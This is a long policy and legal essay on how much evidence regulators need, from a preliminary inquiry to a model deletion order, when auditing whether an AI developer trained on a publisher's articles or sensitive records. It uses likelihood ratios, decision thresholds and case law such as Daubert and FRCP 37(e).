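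The case for such rules is that the developer, not the publisher, chose what to record. Without some penalty, a developer is better off knowing less about its own data. Courts already ease the burden of proof when only one side could know what happened. Cen and colleagues give the example of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that can help a patient who wakes from an operation with a sponge inside, without requiring the patient to show which member of the surgical team left it there. A similar EU rule will cover products, including software, sold after 9 December 2026. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

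The objection is that a rule about missing training records would punish poor bookkeeping as if it were misuse. A sponge is rarely left inside a patient unless somebody was careless, but a developer can lose a dataset list without having taken anything from the publisher's site. If a missing list were enough, the developer would have to be presumed to have used every newspaper. The French bill avoids this by first requiring some sign of use. The publisher Like Company might not have met even that condition, since Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained on its articles.

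How much a missing record proves depends on how often innocent developers lack one too. Suppose that 60 per cent of developers that used an archive have no usable records, compared with 30 per cent of those that did not. The likelihood ratio is then 2. If the regulator thought beforehand that there was a 10 per cent chance of use, the missing records would raise it to only about 18 per cent. Now suppose that the developer deleted the records after the regulator told it to keep them, and that 20 per cent of guilty developers would do this but only 1 per cent of innocent ones. The ratio is 20, and the probability rises to about 69 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

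US civil procedure makes a similar distinction. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge may presume that lost electronic files were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. If the loss was careless, the judge can order milder measures to repair the harm. The rule applies only to files that the party should have kept for a lawsuit, so it may not cover a dataset that a developer deleted years before anyone complained.

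Refusing to produce existing records is a separate case. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup wrote that "all deficiencies must be held against Anthropic", but the company had the information and was asking him to rule in its favour on a point it had to prove. His remark therefore gives little support to a rule against developers whose records no longer exist.

Opponents of adverse inferences can reply that regulators should impose a duty to keep records and fine anyone who breaks it. The regulator would then punish the developer for what it demonstrably did, without having to guess about the articles. This is fairer to a disorganised but innocent company, but it deters developers only if the fine is large enough. Suppose a developer's records would give the regulator a 50 per cent chance of proving a violation worth €15 million. The developer can expect to lose €7.5 million by keeping them, so a €1 million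 fine for having none would be cheaper. The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for withholding requested information as for breaking the underlying rules, which removes much of the incentive to go without records.

The Act requires developers to document their training data, but no provision plainly requires them to keep the data or a list of every document. A developer could delete both, keep a general description and claim to have complied. Keeping everything could also conflict with data protection law, which might require the developer to erase the clinic's letters.

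An index could avoid most of this conflict. The developer would record the source and date of each document and a hash of each paragraph, after removing differences in spacing and punctuation. For ten billion documents of 20 paragraphs each, the hashes would take up about 6.4 terabytes and fit on a few ordinary hard disks. If the developer sent a hash of the whole index to the regulator when training ended, it could not secretly remove the publisher's articles later. The index would miss reworded paragraphs, and it would help only with models trained after the duty began.

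A fine for missing records would also leave the publisher without an answer about its 2,000 articles. To get one, the regulator would have to return to the tests on the model. It could reasonably give a positive result more weight if the developer had destroyed the records that might have contradicted it.

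## How much evidence each regulatory action should need

A regulator with a positive test result and no usable records could write to the developer, fine it or order it to delete the model. Any of these actions, or doing nothing, could be a mistake. Some lawyers want courtroom standards of evidence for regulators, while others think such standards mainly help companies avoid regulation. A middle view is that a regulator needs more evidence when a mistake would do more damage.

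### The case for courtroom standards

US judges use *Daubert* and Rule 702 to exclude unreliable expert testimony, but they often defer to agencies on technical questions. In *Regulatory Daubert*, Raul and Dwyer (2003) proposed that judges apply the same principles when they review agencies' rules. They argued that if the parties to a private lawsuit are entitled to sound science, the public is at least as entitled to it when an agency makes rules for the whole country.

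One proposal is for judges to ask six questions when they review an agency's decision. Did the agency use valid methods? Was the evidence relevant? Did the agency disclose its assumptions and uncertainties? Does the evidence support the conclusion? Did the agency consider every important factor? Is there a rational connection between the facts and the decision? Judges would not replace the agency's scientific conclusions with their own.

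The Environmental Protection Agency classed a chemical as a high-risk air pollutant using a model of how gases disperse, though the chemical was a solid at the relevant temperatures. An appeals court rejected the decision in 1994. An auditor makes a similar mistake by using a test outside the range that its validation studies covered.

Raul and Dwyer limited their proposal to general rules, which judges review after the agency has made them. Miller and Rein (2001), in *Daubert Executive Order*, likewise objected to how readily judges accept agencies' technical claims. Neither argument implies that an agency needs courtroom-grade evidence before it sends a letter. But a developer's lawyers could extend the reasoning to every adverse step, because an audit finding, like a lawsuit, leads to action against one named company. That extension is persuasive for a fine but much less so for a demand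 for records, which the regulator may need to find out whether the audit is reliable.

Two courts have refused to apply *Daubert* to agencies. In 1995, one called such review "intrusive, undeferential, and not required", though it conceded that agencies might document their science better. Bernstein (2015), in *What To Do About Federal Agency Science*, is also sceptical of applying *Daubert* to agencies, although he thinks it has improved expert evidence in court. He sees little reason to believe that judges handle scientific questions better than agencies do.

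McGarity (2005), in *Daubert and the proper role for the courts*, calls the proposal to apply *Daubert* to agencies "a profoundly bad idea". Agencies usually weigh all the evidence together. He fears that *Daubert* would force them into a "corpuscular" approach, in which they judge each study separately, and that this would reward companies for finding and exaggerating flaws in individual studies.

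The difference could decide the publisher's case. Suppose the regulator has three independent pieces of evidence, each six times as probable if the developer used the archive as if it did not. Their combined likelihood ratio is 216 (6 × 6 × 6), but a judge who excluded each piece as inconclusive would leave the regulator with none of this evidence.

In a similar case in 2001, patients who blamed their strokes on a medicine called Parlodel lost without a trial. Wagner (2004) recounts in *Importing Daubert to Administrative Agencies Through the Information Quality Act* that individual studies supported the link, but the judge excluded the experts who had combined them.

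### How demands for better science can cause delay

Wagner argues that Congress deliberately gave environmental agencies a lower burden of proof than courts impose. In the 1970s nobody knew the long-term effects of many chemicals, so people who sued over them could rarely prove what had harmed them. Congress responded with laws that let agencies act before the harm was certain. Applying the courts' burden of proof to agencies would bring back the problem those laws were meant to solve.

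The Information Quality Act lets anyone ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. The manufacturer of the weedkiller atrazine and farmers who used it asked the EPA to disregard new studies of atrazine's effects on hormones, because the agency had not yet approved any tests for such effects. A developer could similarly argue that no test result about training data can count because no regulator has approved such a test. It would not have to show that anything was wrong with a particular result.

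In another case, lawyers defending asbestos companies tried to use *Daubert* to keep a 1986 EPA pamphlet out of court and failed. The pamphlet warned car mechanics about asbestos in brakes. The lawyers then asked the EPA to withdraw it.

Industry filed roughly two-thirds of the petitions to the EPA, but environmental groups filed half of those to the Interior Department and the Forest Service, where a delay might stop logging. This suggests that strict evidence rules favour whoever gains from delay, whether or not that is a company. However, the law was only in its second year, and the EPA was receiving about one petition a month.

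Wagner (2003) predicted that reforms of this kind would make regulatory science worse. Wagner (2005) also objected to letting interested parties fight over the quality of studies that the scientific community could judge collectively. This objection is weaker for membership inference, because the scientific community has not reached a collective judgement.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies the history of regulatory delay to AI. It describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased research to create doubt, then said there was too little evidence to act. The paper quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

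Casper and colleagues' strongest premise is that developers hold most of the evidence and have good reason not to write things down unless the law requires it. They cite published legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing. A regulator that waits for proof before requiring any disclosure may therefore never get it.

The historical argument is limited because it relies on tobacco and the ozone layer, where the early warnings were right. When courts accepted bite-mark evidence, they relied on a method that nobody had validated, and innocent people went to prison. A regulator holding an audit report does not yet know which kind of case it has. The history is a reason to be suspicious when a developer demands certainty, but it is not evidence that the developer used the articles.

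### A threshold that rises with the cost of a mistake

Casper and colleagues distinguish process rules, which govern how developers work and what they report, from substantive rules, which limit what developers may do. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They do not argue for severe penalties on thin evidence.

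They criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, who wrote that "highly committal" policies should meet a high evidentiary standard. Yet the two groups agree that more drastic actions should require stronger evidence. They disagree mainly about how soon to start demanding information.

The best argument for a graded threshold is that wrongly asking for a file is a much smaller mistake than wrongly destroying a model. Inaction can also be a mistake. Raul and Dwyer quote a 2001 ruling about phosphorus in water, in which an appeals court observed that insisting on a rigorous method would itself favour one course of action over another. In another case they cite, the judges thought the EPA's method for limiting pollution from medical-waste incinerators looked irrational, but they left the limits in force while the agency tried to explain them, because the alternative was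 no federal control.

A simple formula makes the comparison exact. Let p be the probability that the developer committed a violation, L the cost of acting wrongly and M the cost of wrongly failing to act. Acting is a mistake only if the developer is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the developer is guilty, so its expected cost is pM. The regulator should act when

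pM > (1 − p)L, which gives p > L / (L + M)

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 50 per cent, the familiar "more likely than not". Now suppose that wrongly failing to demand records is nine times as costly as wrongly demanding them. The threshold for the demand is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If wrongly deleting a model is nine times as costly as wrongly leaving it alone, the threshold for deletion is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent. (These costs are invented.)

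The regulator also needs a prior, the probability of a violation before it sees the audit. Suppose this is 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. To raise the probability to 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, the audit must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. To raise it to 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, the audit must multiply them by 9 × 19, or 171. These factors are the likelihood ratios that the evidence must reach.

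The single-document test in the OLMo 2 experiment had a likelihood ratio of 3.8, which would raise a 5 per cent probability that a developer used a page to about 17 per cent. That supports a demand for records but is far too weak to support deletion. A canary that ranks first among 1,000 candidates is much stronger evidence. If the test would detect half of the developers that used the page, the ratio is at least 500 and the same 5 per cent rises to about 96 per cent. The regulator would still have to show that using the page, or a copy of it, broke the law.

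An auditor who combines weak results to reach a ratio of 171 has to count the articles that the test did not flag as well as those it did. Four independent flags with a ratio of 3.8 each have a combined ratio of about 209. But if those were the only flags from a test of all 2,000 articles with a 1 per cent false positive rate, the overall result would favour the developer, because about 20 flags would appear by chance.

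### Who would dispute the numbers

The developer would object that a demand for records takes up engineers' time and may expose trade secrets, and that deletion also hurts customers who have built products on the model. The publisher would reply that its articles lose value while the regulator hesitates. A clinic's patients might say that no sum of money can make up for having their letters exposed.

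The prior is just as contentious. A developer could argue that publishers often suspect AI companies and may often be wrong. A publisher could answer that developers collect so much of the web that a prior of 5 per cent is far too low, at least for articles without a paywall. The table shows how the required likelihood ratio changes with the prior.

| Prior probability | Ratio needed to demand records (10%) | Ratio needed to delete the model (90%) |
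|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 891 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 171 |
| 20% | None, as the prior is high enough | 36 |
| 50% | None, as the prior is high enough | 9 |

At a prior of 1 per cent, a ratio of 3.8 is too low to justify even a demand for records. At a prior of 20 per cent, the regulator could demand them without any audit. The regulator should therefore state and explain its prior, and should not count the same evidence, such as server logs, in both the prior and the audit. The choice of prior matters less for deletion, because a ratio of 3.8 is too low at every prior in the table.

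Some economists would reject the formula itself. In Kaplow's model in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011), a lower burden of proof deters harmful acts but also discourages useful ones. The best burden in that model differs greatly from any rule based on the probability of guilt. In *Burden of Proof* (2011), Kaplow adds that the factors that determine the best burden are almost entirely different from those behind the more-likely-than-not standard.

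The two approaches can diverge. Suppose fines work so well that few developers still take paywalled articles, and the prior falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The formula now requires evidence about five times as strong, so the regulator fines fewer developers, and some developers start taking the articles again. The formula treats each case separately and doesn't account for how the threshold affects later behaviour.

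A regulator can partly correct for this by defining L and M broadly. L should include lawful work that developers abandon for fear of a false accusation, such as training on news they have licensed. M should include the violations that other developers commit after seeing one go unpunished. Both are hard to estimate, so the thresholds are more useful for comparing actions than for deciding a close case.

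### From a letter to a deletion order

The next table applies the formula to seven actions, starting from a prior of 5 per cent. The thresholds are illustrative, and the regulator must meet any higher standard the law sets.

| Action | Can the regulator undo it? | Main harm if mistaken | Threshold | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary inquiry | Yes | A few days of staff time | 2% | None |
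| Demand for records | Mostly | Legal costs and exposed trade secrets | 10% | 2.1 |
| Model evaluation | Yes, unless the weights leak | Security risk and engineers' time | 25% | 6.3 |
| Public accusation | Rarely | Lost customers and reputation | 60% | 29 |
| Interim restriction | Partly | Lost sales and stranded users | Depends on the danger | Varies |
| Fine | The money, but not the publicity | Punishment of an innocent company | 80% | 76 |
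| Deletion | No | Permanent loss of the model | 90% | 171 |

The reliability of a probability estimate depends on the work behind it, so the quality of the evidence must rise with each regulatory step, along with the required probability. The requirements below cover the evidence a regulator must already have before taking each step.

| Action | Validity | Error rate | Independence | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
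| Preliminary inquiry | A plausible reason for suspicion | None | The accuser discloses its interests | The original outputs |
| Demand for records | The method has worked on some models with known training data | A rough ratio and all failed attempts | The auditor may work for the accuser | Complete prompts, outputs and settings |
| Model evaluation | Published tests on similar documents | False positive rate with its upper bound | An outsider has checked the analysis | The model version and time of each query |
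| Public accusation | Tests on similar models and documents | A ratio for each innocent explanation | A second team has repeated the work | A full log that the developer can inspect |
| Interim restriction | At least one test with known answers | An upper bound, updated as evidence arrives | The regulator's own experts agree | A preserved copy of the model |
| Fine | Full validation, or confirmation from records | An upper bound low enough for the threshold | Experts without ties to either side, working to a registered plan | An unbroken record, including the regulator's own queries |
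| Deletion | As for a fine, plus records or planted markers | A ratio that allows for human error | Two teams that chose their own methods | As for a fine, with a sealed copy of the model |

A preliminary inquiry can begin with a private letter asking whether the developer collected pages from the newspaper's site. The letter should also ask the developer to preserve the model and its records. The regulator does not need a test result when the threshold for an inquiry is below the prior probability.

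A regulator can demand records without requiring the developer to hand over the whole dataset. Cen and colleagues observe that one kind of access can often replace another, so a developer can offer the kind it considers least risky. In the New York Times litigation, OpenAI objected that the newspapers had made nearly 500 million requests for it to admit facts. The search appears to have narrowed to the newspapers' web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles. A regulator could start with a similar search for the publisher's 2,000 articles, although it would miss paraphrases.

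Cen and colleagues also suggest that a request for access should fail if the accuser can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has. But *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, quotes a researcher who found that many agencies lack the authority to make companies keep or hand over data, code and models.

Model evaluation comes later because it puts the developer's weights at risk. Someone could steal them from an expert who is able to copy them, and nobody could then get them back. The European Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing that expert, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

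A public accusation needs stronger evidence than its legal effect suggests, because a regulator can repay a mistaken fine with interest but cannot bring back customers who left after a press release. The regulator should give the developer time to reply before making the accusation. If other publishers need a warning, the regulator can tell them how to check their own server logs without naming a company.

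A serious danger can justify an interim restriction on less evidence than an accusation would need, so these restrictions do not fit neatly into the order. The regulator should set an expiry date and reconsider the restriction whenever new evidence arrives. *Precautionary Principle in Adjudicating Uncertainties* criticises World Trade Organization tribunals for relying on "snapshot compliance", which leaves little room to adapt as knowledge changes.

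The lightest and heaviest actions differ especially widely in the false positive rates they allow. Suppose a test catches half of the developers that used an archive. To reach the likelihood ratio of 2.1 needed for the lightest action, its false positive rate must be below about 24 per cent, which an auditor can show with 95 per cent confidence by running 12 trials without an error. To reach the ratio of 171 needed for the heaviest, the rate must be below about 0.3 per cent, which takes more than 1,000 trials without an error, each on a different archive.

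Very few statistical tests of training data could therefore support deleting a model on their own, though planted markers or the developer's own records could. Even then, the regulator should have a neutral party keep a sealed copy of the model until all appeals are over, because deletion would otherwise destroy evidence that might prove the regulator wrong.

### Weak evidence about patients' letters

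When the alleged data are very sensitive, the formula can uncomfortably favour withdrawing a product even though the allegation is probably false. Suppose that an audit with a likelihood ratio of 3.8 suggests that a developer trained a chatbot on a clinic's letters to patients with HIV. If the prior probability was 5 per cent, the audit raises it to about 17 per cent. If wrongly withdrawing the chatbot would do 100 units of harm and leaving the letters exposed would do 900, the threshold for withdrawal is 10 per cent. The probability exceeds the threshold, so the regulator should apparently withdraw the chatbot.

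The calculation goes wrong because it leaves out less burdensome options. A filter that stops the chatbot from linking a private person's name to a diagnosis might impose a burden of 5 units and prevent nine-tenths of the harm. The threshold for ordering it would then be 5/(5 + 810), or about 0.6 per cent. With the filter in place, only 90 units of harm would remain, and the threshold for withdrawal would rise to 100/(100 + 90), or about 53 per cent. The regulator should order the filter, demand the records and leave the chatbot available for now.

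An unvalidated test is no more reliable when the stakes are high. Its likelihood ratio might be 1, so its result would leave the probability at 5 per cent. A 5 per cent probability would still justify the filter, but only because it imposes so little burden.

An accuser could also exploit the formula by alleging that more alarming data was involved, so the regulator should ask for separate evidence of the danger. The clinic can show that the letters exist and contain diagnoses, and the auditor can test whether the chatbot reveals any of them. If a thorough attempt finds nothing, the case for urgency is weaker, even though the developer may have used the letters.

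### Strong evidence from a competitor

Suppose that a rival AI company sends the regulator a log in which the developer's chatbot recites 600 words of the newspaper's paywalled report on a parish council. A genuine recitation would be powerful evidence, but the rival would profit from an investigation and could have forged the log, pasted the report into an earlier conversation or left out other results.

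The regulator can include these possibilities in the ratio. If 2 per cent of innocent developers would face such a log because of a rival's error or dishonesty, the ratio cannot exceed 50, however unlikely the passage is to appear by chance. With a prior of 5 per cent, that gives a probability of at most about 72 per cent. This is more than enough for a demand for records or an evaluation, but not for a fine. It passes the 60 per cent threshold for a public accusation, but the regulator should still wait for a second team to repeat the work.

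The regulator should investigate the log even though it came from a competitor, who may have the skill and motive to find violations that others miss. The regulator's experts should try to reproduce the passage on a preserved version of the model, without the competitor's involvement. If they succeed and can rule out that the competitor supplied the text, the regulator can disregard the competitor's motives.

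Wagner proposes that researchers disclose who paid them and whether the sponsor could suppress or rewrite their results. She cites several studies that found sponsored research tends to favour the sponsor. Such disclosure would help here, because a rival might have tested 20 developers and reported the results for only one.

Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article on evidence-based policy had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. These undisclosed affiliations are a good reason to examine the writers' reasoning, but they do not refute the claim that drastic measures need strong evidence.

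Under EU law, a company that builds products on a model can complain to the European Commission, which must hear the company's views before closing a case that began with its complaint. Such a company may also compete with the model's developer. The Regulation gives the publisher no similar right to be heard.

### When the investigation is the punishment

A developer might object that the early steps are not mild. The developer has to pay lawyers and divert engineers, and if the news leaks, customers may leave before anyone has proved anything. The objection is serious, because legal demands can harm people even when they lead nowhere. Wagner, who wants regulators to be able to act early, describes lawyers sending sweeping subpoenas to scientists whose findings had damaged their clients' cases. Courts quashed most of the subpoenas that the scientists challenged, but at least one prominent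 researcher gave up a tenured post in disgust.

The EU's time limits add to the pressure on developers. The European Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. Court proceedings can extend this further. If the Commission formally opens a case and later drops it, it must issue a decision. The Regulation does not require a decision if the Commission only requests documents or tests a model before dropping the matter, so a developer could wait years without knowing whether it is still under suspicion.

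Casper and colleagues respond to a similar complaint by arguing that reporting duties are much lighter than limits on what developers may do, and that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what is proposed. This answer is reasonable for duties that apply to every developer, but less convincing when a regulator singles out one company after an accusation.

The objection changes the result if it is right about the harm. If a mistaken demand for records does three times as much harm as the earlier example assumed, the threshold rises from 10 to 25 per cent, and the likelihood ratio needed to reach it from a prior of 5 per cent rises from 2.1 to 6.3. A single-document test with a ratio of 3.8 would then no longer justify the demand.

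The regulator can demand a search on less evidence if it limits the harm the demand does to innocent companies. It can ask a company confidentially to search for the 2,000 articles, set a date for its decision and confirm in writing if it finds nothing. It can also make some checks routine, such as searching every large developer's records once a year for a random sample of publishers' articles. Innocent companies would still have to pay for these searches, but customers and investors would have no reason to treat a search as a sign of guilt.
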